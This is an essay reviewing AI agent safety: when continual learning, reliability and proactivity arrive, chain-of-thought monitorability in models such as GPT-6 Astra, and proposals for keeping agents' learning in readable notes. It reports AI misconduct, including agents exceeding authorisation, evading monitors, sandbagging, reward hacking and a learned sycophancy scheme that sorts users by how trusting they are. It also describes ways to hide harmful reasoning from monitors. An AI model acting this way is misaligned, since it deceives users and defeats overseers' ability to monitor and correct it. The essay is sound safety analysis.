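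This order makes more sense if agents learn by keeping notes than by updating their weights, because the owner can delete a note the day it is written. In either case, the argument for this order depends on drift in short jobs predicting drift in long ones. A developer could test that by letting many copies of an agent learn on short jobs, ranking them by how far they drifted, and then giving them all long jobs to see whether the ranking holds. If it didn't, auditing short jobs would not have prepared auditors for long ones, and I would no longer see much advantage in this order.

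### Proactivity before reliability

Suppose the agent starts two jobs a week without being asked, each with 20 steps. If it gets 99% of steps right, about 18% of the jobs go wrong, or about 19 a year. At 99.9% per step, about two a year would go wrong. Waiting for this higher reliability before letting the agent start jobs unasked would therefore prevent about nine in ten of these accidents.

An unreliable agent will fail at most long harmful plans. But MJ Rathbun's attack took only a few steps, which a fairly unreliable agent can manage. So this order leads to more accidents and gives little protection against deliberate harm that takes only a few steps.

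Some business customers also seem cautious about letting agents act without a person's approval. Serval sells agents that handle IT work for large organisations, such as managing employees' access to software. Its chief executive says in CNA's *Serval triples valuation to $3 billion as businesses adopt AI workflow automation* that customers still generally want a person to approve password resets, access to applications and changes to sensitive systems.

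I would reverse this judgement for an agent that can only notify its owner or write drafts, because nineteen botched drafts a year waste very little time. So developers could safely add some kinds of proactivity early, but they should wait until late to give agents permission to act.

### All three together

Suppose the agent has learned from the owner's reactions that the owner likes fast payments and finds second signatures a nuisance. A timer starts the agent, and it decides to change the firm's access permissions so that payments are no longer held up. It works on this for three weeks without making a mistake. Its goal has shifted since testing, it can carry out a long plan, and nobody requested the work, so a monitor has no request to compare its actions with.

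Losing several safeguards at once can be much worse than losing one. Suppose valid test results, the agent's own fallibility and the need for a human request would each independently stop nine harmful projects in ten. With all three safeguards, one harmful project in 1,000 gets through. With two, one in 100 does, and with none, they all do. Real safeguards overlap, so the true increase would probably be smaller. If the agent gains the missing capabilities one at a time, the developer can at least try to replace each safeguard before losing the next.

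Faults are also harder to trace. When the owner discovers the new permissions, the developer needs to know whether learning, longer runs or proactivity caused the problem. If they interact, the developer has to test all eight combinations, with and without each capability. At 2,300 prompts per combination, that takes 18,400 prompts for one behaviour, compared with 4,600 to test a single change.

This order looks like the worst if the capabilities arrive suddenly. If all three improved in small steps, with tests in between, it might be better than a large jump in any one of them. The capabilities can also make one another safer. OpenAI's long-running model stayed aligned for longer when it remembered its instructions better, and an agent that learns its owner's limits and reports its own mistakes may be safer than one that is merely reliable. If experiments showed that such combinations reduce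 misconduct on long, unrequested jobs, this order should no longer be ranked last.

### Can the gaps close separately?

These orders assume that developers can close one gap while leaving another open. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, suggests that this is hard to do with learning and long-horizon performance. The group gave agents 134 tasks in areas such as software, science, finance and law. Human experts had spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and the agents could work for at least 12 hours. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but they could learn during a task by running their own tests and submitting work to a separate judge, which returned scores or criticism.

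An agent's score can rise over a longer run because the agent is learning or because it has more chances to get lucky. To separate these effects, ByteDance tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, with 12 hours per task in each. The agent either worked continuously, keeping its files and feedback, or made six two-hour attempts, with everything erased between them and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100 and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, so experience added 6.9 points beyond what repeated attempts achieved.

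On a set of 42 tasks, Opus also scored higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. The gain was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12 hours, even though Opus could keep files outside its context with either window.

Averaged over many tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent working, S_max is the highest score the agent seems able to reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β sets how steep the curve is. ByteDance explains the shape by supposing that each solved part of a task helps with the parts connected to it. If x is the share of the attainable score reached so far, then

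dx/d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress on this logarithmic timescale is slow at the start, when the agent has little to build on, and again near the end, when little remains to solve. If this is right, agents can do long tasks largely because they learn during them. But the good fit does not prove the explanation, because several other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well.

Data from the first 6.5 hours also predicted the average score for the rest of the run to within about a point. That is encouraging for auditors who want to forecast how a learning agent will change, but the forecast didn't cover conduct. On individual tasks, agents got stuck for long periods, made sudden breakthroughs and sometimes got worse. An auditor examining one wholesaler's agent has only one such irregular history to work from.

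Newer models also learn faster within a task. ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which different models made similarly poor first attempts, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, and ByteDance estimates that the improvement doubles about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions raised their score, so more frequent submissions do not explain the trend. Developers who improve performance on long tasks are therefore probably improving this kind of learning too, whether they mean to or not.

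Developers still control what remains after the task. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that an agent's memories are functionally the same as compaction, in which a model whose context is full writes a summary so that it can continue. If the bookkeeping agent can summarise the first week of a month-end close for use in the second, it can leave the same summary for next month. But the developer can also let the agent learn during the close and then erase everything it learned.

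ByteDance erased the agent's experience during a task, so the 6.9 points do not measure the loss from erasing it between tasks. That loss might be negligible if the next job is unrelated, but it could be considerable if the next job is another monthly close. The rule also needs a clear end to each task. If the owner treats the whole year's accounts as one task, the agent can accumulate lessons from January to December without breaking the rule.

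Weight-based learning is easier to keep separate, because most deployed agents cannot update their weights. That could change as agents get better at long technical jobs. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, with training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

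The evidence is limited to one family of models and to maths, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build up. Still, the evidence suggests how a capable agent might one day gain the missing ability to learn without its developer adding a learning system. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

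Developers can work on the missing capabilities separately to some extent, but they should expect progress on one to affect the others. An owner can limit an agent's proactivity by removing the timer that wakes it, but the agent can still widen a task someone has given it, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations. Composer became less willing to edit code as a side effect of its rewards.

### How much danger does learning add by itself?

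Better performance on long tasks may bring some learning with it, but Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI timelines, has argued that continual learning may not add much extreme danger in the next few years. In his account, initial training on text gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep ability in narrow skills that developers choose before release.

Learning that only adapts an agent to its workplace would stay shallow. A bookkeeping agent would learn the suppliers' names and the owner's preferences, but would not become an expert hacker. Nesov thinks such agents could still be valuable enough to displace many workers, and that this could make politicians take AI more seriously before the worst dangers arrive. He limits the claim to the years before roughly 2029 to 2031, when much more computing power could mean it no longer holds. He also excludes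 agents that use reinforcement learning to teach themselves new skills.

One reply was that continual learning would let agents do much longer tasks. ByteDance's results modestly support this, but only for learning within a task. Another concern is that shallow learning could gradually develop into the deeper kind. One participant therefore wanted companies to explain publicly how their systems learn, so that outsiders could judge how close the companies are to agents that train themselves.

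Shallow learning could also become powerful if it covers many jobs. If thousands of copies do different jobs and the developer combines what they learn, one model could become competent at all of them without a breakthrough in how it learns. Even a fixed judge of the model's conduct might not stop workplace rewards from eroding its earlier training. Under strong pressure to score well, the model may learn to fool the judge, and weak correction may eventually fail to keep up with the drift.

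The political benefit is doubtful too. Critics pointed out that the public rarely distinguishes one kind of AI progress from another, and that groups trying to protect jobs might gain more from the attention than groups worried about safety.

Nesov's argument concerns extinction and the loss of human control. Shallow learning can still cause less severe harm, like the bad medical advice and the unverified payment in the memory experiments. I think his distinction is useful for the extreme risks, because an agent that learns a firm's routines is much less worrying than one that can choose a new skill and train itself in it. Developers therefore have more reason to delay the second kind of agent.

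### The order so far

As of late 2026, agents' ability to finish long tasks has improved most where a program can check the result. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths but is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Naam's comparison with companies' internal data suggests that agents are also much less reliable on ordinary, messy work.

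Text-based learning has spread at the same time. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*.

Updating a model's weights from live use is rarer, but companies already sell products that do it. Cursor built its five-hour loop for programming, while Trajectory retrains open models for businesses. UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* reports that investors valued Trajectory at $300 million, that it is opening its platform to the public, and that it has several competitors. These products still learn much less flexibly than a human employee, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that an Anthropic researcher predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

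Proactivity has advanced less in mainstream products. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not stay within its authorisation, and Serval's customers still want to approve sensitive actions. But anyone can run OpenClaw on a timer, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, so people can use proactive agents even when the large companies are cautious.

The actual order is therefore closest to reliability before continual learning, but the two overlap a lot, and some of that order's advantages are missing. Agents have become better at finishing tasks whose results can be checked, but they do not yet stay within limits dependably, and many already carry notes from one session to the next.

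Agents already have some memory, so it is too late for the industry to perfect their reliability first. Developers can still require agents to obey instructions better before giving them longer tasks, and can withhold permission to send messages or spend money. They can also choose between updating the weights of one shared model, which they test before release, and letting each customer's copy change separately. But a company that sells open models or retraining tools may choose differently, and the others cannot prevent it.

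They may not have long to decide. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. At that rate, models would improve as much during a two-year project to develop audits for learning agents as they used to in four years. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate would put the equivalent at 2.6 to 6 years. The public cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

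## Visible reasoning: an earlier attempt to favour a safer design

AI developers have had one chance to keep a safer design while their models improved. Since 2024, leading models have worked through hard problems in text that people can read, although researchers knew of designs that would do the same work in numbers nobody can read. Many safety researchers wanted developers to keep the readable design. This is the closest precedent for keeping other safer designs, such as agents that store what they learn in readable notes.

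### Text or numbers

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a long list of numbers and passes the result to the next. After the last layer, the model produces one token, adds it to its input and starts again from the first layer. The number of steps that fit into one pass through the layers is the model's depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one pass, so they write down an intermediate result and read it back in. This written working is the model's *chain of thought*.

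Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which results from the upper layers can reach the lower layers only as tokens. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each using one layer and depending on the step before. The model needs ten passes, so it has to write something down at least nine times.

A looped Transformer sends its numbers through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If ten of the 100 layers run eight times each, the model can do 170 steps between tokens instead of 100, and nobody can read the intermediate results. Researchers call this unreadable reasoning *neuralese*. The design is attractive because it can reduce the computing power a model needs. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary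 ones with 50% to 90% less.

### Why readable reasoning helps oversight

Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent pays a large bill in four instalments. The payments might just reflect the supplier's terms. But if the agent has written in its reasoning that four smaller payments won't need the owner's approval, a monitor can stop the first one before it leaves the account.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning could catch reward hacking in programming tasks far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it was monitoring.

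A model's visible reasoning is informative partly because developers usually reward only the final answer, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. If a developer penalises suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons why a model writes down its reasoning. It needs to on hard tasks, and it often does so out of habit on easier ones. The need is a better safeguard than the habit, which a model can lose. But even on a hard task, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Some harmful acts, probably including splitting a payment, also need very little reasoning.

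### Christiano's argument in 2023

In 2023, many agents were programs such as AutoGPT, which broke a goal into steps and had a language model carry out each one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wanted evaluators to publish more about what such agents could do. One worry was that this would help people build better agents. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that faster progress on such agents might be neutral for safety, or even good.

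His first reason was that people could understand the steps and the information passed between them. Better agent software would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker underlying models, which he thought were less likely to be deceptive.

His other reason concerned timing. Companies were spending billions on larger models, and if they neglected agent software, an overhang of easy improvements would build up. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by a day in 2023 would give back half a day later, and that a day with very powerful AI systems around was worth about twice as much for safety work. If r is the fraction of a day returned and v the relative value of a later day, the trade breaks even when

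r · v = 1

His guesses of 0.5 for r and 2 for v give a product of 1, which is break-even. He was sympathetic to any r from 0 to 0.9, which gives a product from 0 to 1.8 if v is 2, and he thought v could be much higher. The calculation therefore doesn't establish whether the overall effect is positive, and he didn't claim that it did. He leaned towards thinking it was positive, but strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, because companies would be looking for the same improvements anyway.

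The main objection in the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* came from a user called habryka, who doubted that agents would keep working in steps people could follow. He expected companies to train them by reinforcement learning on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would make them hard to audit. He also predicted that written reasoning would become a less faithful record as models improved, because they would do more of the work internally. Christiano offered to bet that the gap between a model's snap answers and its written reasoning would widen, and guessed that training on whole tasks would make at most a marginal difference.

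Habryka was right about the training, since reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models that came next, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were very different from AutoGPT. Christiano was right that thinking in text would matter a great deal. But he also thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, and Composer and the Hugging Face agents have since shown otherwise. His argument was about agents assembled from understandable parts, so it lends little support to speeding up the kind that companies built. Nobody can rerun the years since 2023 to check his guess about timing.

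### From o1 to a joint appeal

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and scored high enough on a mathematics qualifier to place among the top 500 students in the United States.

Customers paid for o1's reasoning but could not read it. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI's 2024 explanation that it might later want to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company hid the reasoning mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable, and only secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. The 2024 explanation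 supports the first motive, though only OpenAI can know how it ranked the two.

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations asked developers to protect this kind of monitoring. They wanted developers to build good tests of *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing, and to publish the results with each model. The results would also inform decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability fell, or document its reasons for adopting a design with unreadable reasoning.

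The appeal was mild. The researchers spoke for themselves, not their employers, and they neither set a minimum score nor asked for a ban on looped models. They also accepted that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large gain in alignment. OpenAI acted on part of the appeal by publishing a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which it later used on GPT-6 Astra.

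### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements.

In the main tests, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

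Monitors given only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap was due to Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap largely closed when Astra wrote at length, except in tests of destructive actions and in one set of health questions. In those health questions, the test had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the test. Monitors given only the actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol, while those given everything generally scored lower.

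Other tests measured abilities that could make monitoring harder.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such an instruction (AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| 50% time horizon on maths problems, with no written reasoning (AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

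The instructions in the first test were harmless, such as using only lowercase letters, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The last row matters because when a model works without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can see only its actions. AISI warned that the 30.9-minute figure could be too high if Astra had already seen some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

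OpenAI did test that by instructing Astra to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that also saw Astra's actions were much better at catching sabotage, but OpenAI doubted that it could reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, and inferred that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that a model can write down the harmless parts of a harmful plan. The bookkeeping agent could work out due dates and amounts in its written reasoning without mentioning why it was splitting the payment.

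OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to new situations. The system card does not give a figure for that limit.

### Disputed causes

The cause matters because a developer can reverse a design decision more easily than it can stop models from becoming more capable. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly graded Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not explain the model's greater control over its reasoning. Pachocki points to models that can do more without writing anything and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. He adds that reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other agents, and developers have to supervise those messages.

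Critics suspected the architecture. Just before the release, The Information reported that Astra used looping in part of its design. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident for Redwood Research, said that if this was true, it might be the worst development yet for AI safety. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the reasoning and that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

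*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater ability cannot explain the whole drop, because the earlier trend would have put AISI's maths figure at five to nine minutes, not 30.9. That gap is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it could also come from test problems in the training data.

OpenAI's later research partly supports each side. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better initial training and some changes of architecture improve models' ability to reason without text, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Even so, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor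 by reading their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, pointed out that other companies might take looping further even if OpenAI did not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped write the 2025 appeal. According to *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, they had been raising concerns about monitorability. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns. The three dispute its account.

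### Choice, commerce or luck

The evidence best supports the explanation that readable reasoning spread because it worked best, rather than because developers chose it for safety or because it sold well. Korbak, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected agents to reason in numbers that nobody could read, and says "we were lucky". Transformers needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and they had learned to write from human text. Christiano notes that people discovered the technique independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, so it evidently didn't need safety researchers to promote it.

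This is hard to separate from commercial usefulness, because customers pay for better answers. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning when it sold the model, so customers were not paying to read it. Commercial pressure can also favour less readable reasoning. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length could sometimes match a larger one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Looping could also bring savings, and reasoning that nobody can read is harder for competitors to copy.

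The design survived partly through deliberate choice. OpenAI tried not to train on the reasoning, and says it limited the looping in Astra. Both decisions probably helped, though the evidence for them comes mostly from OpenAI. Neither shows that a developer will keep a safer design when that requires a large sacrifice. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how much speed or performance it gave up by limiting the loops. So far, the evidence mainly shows that a safer design prevailed while it was also the most capable one, and weakened once models could do more without it.

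### The dispute over human feedback

Researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training favours the answers it predicts they will like. The method made models much easier to steer. It also made them pleasant enough for the general public to use, which brought in money and competition and probably sped up work on more dangerous systems.

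Pachocki cites human feedback and readable reasoning as safety advances that were closely tied to general progress in AI. Defenders of human feedback can say that without it, models would have ignored people's wishes. Critics can reply that such models would have sold badly, which would have left more time for safety research.

The effect of human feedback depends largely on what would have happened without it, a question one commenter also raised about Christiano's post. If companies would have found an equally good method six months later, human feedback brought its benefits and harms forward by only six months. If they would have settled for a worse method that sold just as well, human feedback made models safer with little loss of time. The critics' case is strongest if no other method would have produced a popular product for years.

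Human feedback also had side effects. Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and habryka argued in 2023 that, by favouring short answers, human feedback was already pushing models to do more of their planning out of sight.

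## The proposal to keep agents' learning in readable text

Readable reasoning spread mainly because it worked. Continual learning is at an earlier stage, so developers may still have time to choose a safer version on purpose. In 2026, Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, proposed that safety researchers help to advance learning that people can read and reverse before learning hidden in a model's weights. The series comes from Aether, a research group that studies the safety of language-model agents, and includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*

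The proposal's ideal agent would look much like Anthropic's Claude Code. It would keep its lasting memories in plain language, add each one by calling a tool, and reason at length in text when using them. People could edit any memory or undo any update.

Subramani and colleagues expect agents to keep some lessons in their weights, because weights store those lessons more efficiently than text. The wholesaler's bookkeeping agent can easily write down that two names belong to one supplier, but a feel for which invoices look odd may be hard to put into words. They therefore aim to find designs in which the most efficient split between text and weights leaves more of the learning in text.

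### Four design choices

An agent's memory can be easy to oversee in one respect and hard in another. Subramani and colleagues identify four choices developers have to make.

| Choice | Easier to oversee | Harder to oversee | What the wholesaler gains from the easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Sentences | Lists of numbers | The owner can read the note about the supplier |
| Retrieval | A search that people can follow | A search over numbers, with no clear reason for each result | The owner can see why a note from March came up in June |
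| Separation | Memories in a part that people can detach | Memories mixed into the main model | The owner can run the agent without the note |
| Use | The agent discusses the memory in its written reasoning | The memory affects the model's internal activity directly | A monitor can see that a note about signatures influenced a payment |

Storing memories as sentences is not enough if the other three choices are made badly. The owner could read every note and still not know which ones the agent would retrieve for a particular payment. Separation matters because testers need to compare the agent with and without its notes. Visible use of the notes is probably the hardest to guarantee, because a model that writes down little of its reasoning can act on a note without mentioning it.

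Subramani and colleagues also suggest a benchmark that scores how readable a learning method is, so that engineers have something to improve. They see a risk that engineers would chase small gains in the score when the important difference is between storing lessons in text and storing them in weights.

### Why an early lead might last

If agents that keep notes can do jobs lasting months, software companies will build tools that rely on notes. Developers will find ways for agents to share notes, and will read the notes to work out why an agent went wrong. Many of these tools might not work with weight-based learning. Subramani and colleagues argue that weight-based learning would then have to be much better than notes before companies adopted it. They think readable reasoning is protected in a similar way, because companies already find it useful.

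The protection depends on how much a company would gain by switching. Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping agents would have to spend $3 million to rebuild its tools around weight-based learning. If the change earned an extra $1 million a year, the company would recover the cost in three years and might well stay with notes. If the change earned an extra $12 million a year, it would recover the cost in three months.

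The argument is also weaker if companies can combine the two methods. A company could keep its notes and tools and add weight updates, so it would have little to rebuild. The owner could still read the notes, but they would no longer contain everything the agent had learned. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor even though OpenAI did not abandon written reasoning.

### Learning by rewriting the instructions

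Text can store more than facts and preferences. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested whether it could also replace some reinforcement learning. Prompt optimization improves a model's reward by changing its standing instructions (the system prompt) and leaving its weights alone. They used a method called GEPA, which works roughly as follows:

1. A model attempts a batch of tasks under the current instructions.
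2. A reward function scores the answers.
3. A second model, the optimizer, reads the tasks, answers and scores, and writes new instructions that it expects to score better.
4. The procedure tries out the new instructions and repeats the cycle.

Any strategy the optimizer discovers, including a dishonest one, has to go into the instructions. To see whether people could spot dishonest strategies, Biddulph and Carroll built three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In another, the model had to build chains of words and criticise its own work, and it could score better by hiding the flaws.

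In the third setting, users asked about false or speculative ideas. The model's memory of each user showed whether they tended to trust AI advice or check it. The reward function favoured agreeing with the trusting users, which is roughly how feedback from real users can produce sycophancy.

The optimized instructions set out the whole scheme, starting with a check of the model's memory of the user. If the user normally consulted professionals or checked facts, the model should explain the user's suspicion away as stress or coincidence. If the user normally followed advice without question, the model should confirm the suspicion and recommend measures such as shielding. Models that had learned the same scheme by reinforcement learning only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they did not believe what they were telling the user, and very rarely mentioned sorting users by how trusting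 they were.

In all three settings, instructions that caused frequent cheating usually described the cheating. They did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models that learned to cheat about as often through reinforcement learning. But Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can cheat without reasoning about it, so the comparison favours prompt optimization. On harder tasks, a model's reasoning might reveal more.

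A developer can also delete the dishonest parts of the instructions and keep the rest. In the sycophancy setting, cleaning removed the instruction to confirm delusions but kept the ones to cite psychology and stress and to give professional-sounding advice. Cleaning generally reduced cheating and improved performance on what the researchers actually wanted. They used a language model to clean the instructions, but each run produces only one set, so a person could check it carefully with much less work than reading 130,000 words of an agent's notes.

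### Where prompt optimization falls short

In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. GEPA makes a few large changes instead of many small ones, and some strategies may be hard to express in words. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing the optimizer examples from a model that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning, which helped even without that model's written reasoning. But this approach requires training a model's weights first, so it is better suited to explaining what a model has learned than to avoiding weight-based learning. Prompt-based methods can also struggle when the work keeps changing, because they adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on later ones.

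The instructions show only what the optimizer has added. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimization, so the optimizer did not need to add an instruction to omit it. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent that already tended to skip second signatures could keep skipping them with no mention of it in its notes.

Cleaning also failed in a few cases, where it removed the main description of the cheating but left other phrases that indirectly encouraged it. Other methods of optimizing prompts can produce random-looking strings that change a model's behaviour but mean nothing to a reader. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely unreadable prompt, and they expect one only if somebody trains the optimizer to write that way.

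*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking through weights, output selection and text, and reaches a compatible conclusion. Prompts are unusually easy to inspect, but developers still have to test the behaviour they produce, and no method is always the safest.

Subramani and colleagues accept that a single prompt probably can't hold everything an agent needs to learn. They would like researchers to combine the methods, putting the updates most important for safety into text and leaving the rest to reinforcement learning. But it is hard to know which updates matter for safety. Few people would have expected strategies for repairing software to matter before the misevolution experiments linked them to weaker refusals.

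### Limiting the influence of hidden learning

Another idea from Subramani and colleagues allows an agent to change its weights but limits how much the changes can affect its work. The developer keeps the released model, which testers have examined, and runs it beside the version that has learned on the job. At each step, the developer measures how far the learned version's probabilities p differ from the released model's probabilities q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

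D = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The sum runs over the possible next tokens x, and the result is in bits. Once the total for a task passes a set limit, the released model takes over the writing. If developers trained the agent under this rule, it might learn to depart from the released model only at the few points where its experience helps.

For example, suppose the released model would hold a payment for a second signature 99% of the time, while the learned version would send it without one 90% of the time. Treated as a single choice between two tokens, this difference uses about 5.5 bits, so a limit of 50 bits would allow nine such decisions in one task. The limit would stop a general change of character, but even a small departure from the tested model can be serious, and nine payments sent without a second signature could do a lot of damage. Subramani and colleagues present the proposal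 as a direction for research and are not sure it is the most promising one.

### Will the better method win anyway?

All this work would be wasted if companies were bound to adopt whichever method performs best. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argues more broadly in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. The essay compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. It mentions the worldwide halt to human cloning and the near end of nuclear power in the United States as apparent counterexamples, but maintains that people have much less control than they suppose.

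In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this determinism and argues that differential development is achievable. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very good at coordinating yet, but objects that Mechanize leaves out the possibility that it will improve. A civilisation that could act on shared intentions could choose its path through the available technologies.

The Aether proposal can be worthwhile even if technological progress is largely predetermined, because it doesn't require anyone to prevent weight-based learning forever. If good text-based agents delayed weight-based learning by two years, and auditors used the time to develop tests for drift, the order would have mattered even though weight-based learning still arrived. Mechanize's claim about order challenges the proposal more directly, but a general tendency for inventions to arrive in sequence is weak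 evidence about whether a company will choose notes or weight updates first. Promoting text-based learning should matter most where the two methods perform about equally well, and hardly at all where one is far ahead.

A researcher whom Subramani and colleagues surveyed objected more narrowly that either one way of learning on the job is better or it isn't, and that so many people are looking for the better way that a few safety researchers are unlikely to affect the result. This objection is harder to answer than the one in Mechanize's essay, because it could be true even if societies can steer technology. A large developer that sets the default for millions of users has more influence than a small group publishing a method, so the proposal probably depends on persuading such a developer.

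### Does open-ended learning need new weights?

Companies would quickly stop keeping agents' learning in text if text couldn't support the kind of learning they want most. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring knowledge, which can include entirely new ways of thinking. He points out that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between.

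Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, bases his argument partly on the limits of imitation. Suppose a Transformer learns to predict a game-playing program's moves as the program improves over a million rounds of training, and the developer then freezes the Transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program's improvement, the Transformer would have to reproduce, with its internal activity alone, the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights. Byrnes thinks that is impossible in practice. In his view, a language model might imitate a person before or after a month of studying mathematics, but it could not imitate the learning itself well enough to continue it through years of work in a new field.

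Byrnes also imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting several textbooks on the subject into its context. He strongly predicts that the model could not solve problems that go beyond the textbooks or develop the ideas further. Each concept depends on others, so a sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrix multiplication. Before writing each token, the model has only as many steps as it has layers to make sense of all this. He thinks written reasoning doesn't help, because the model also has to understand its own notes from scratch. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, so the same page gradually becomes easier.

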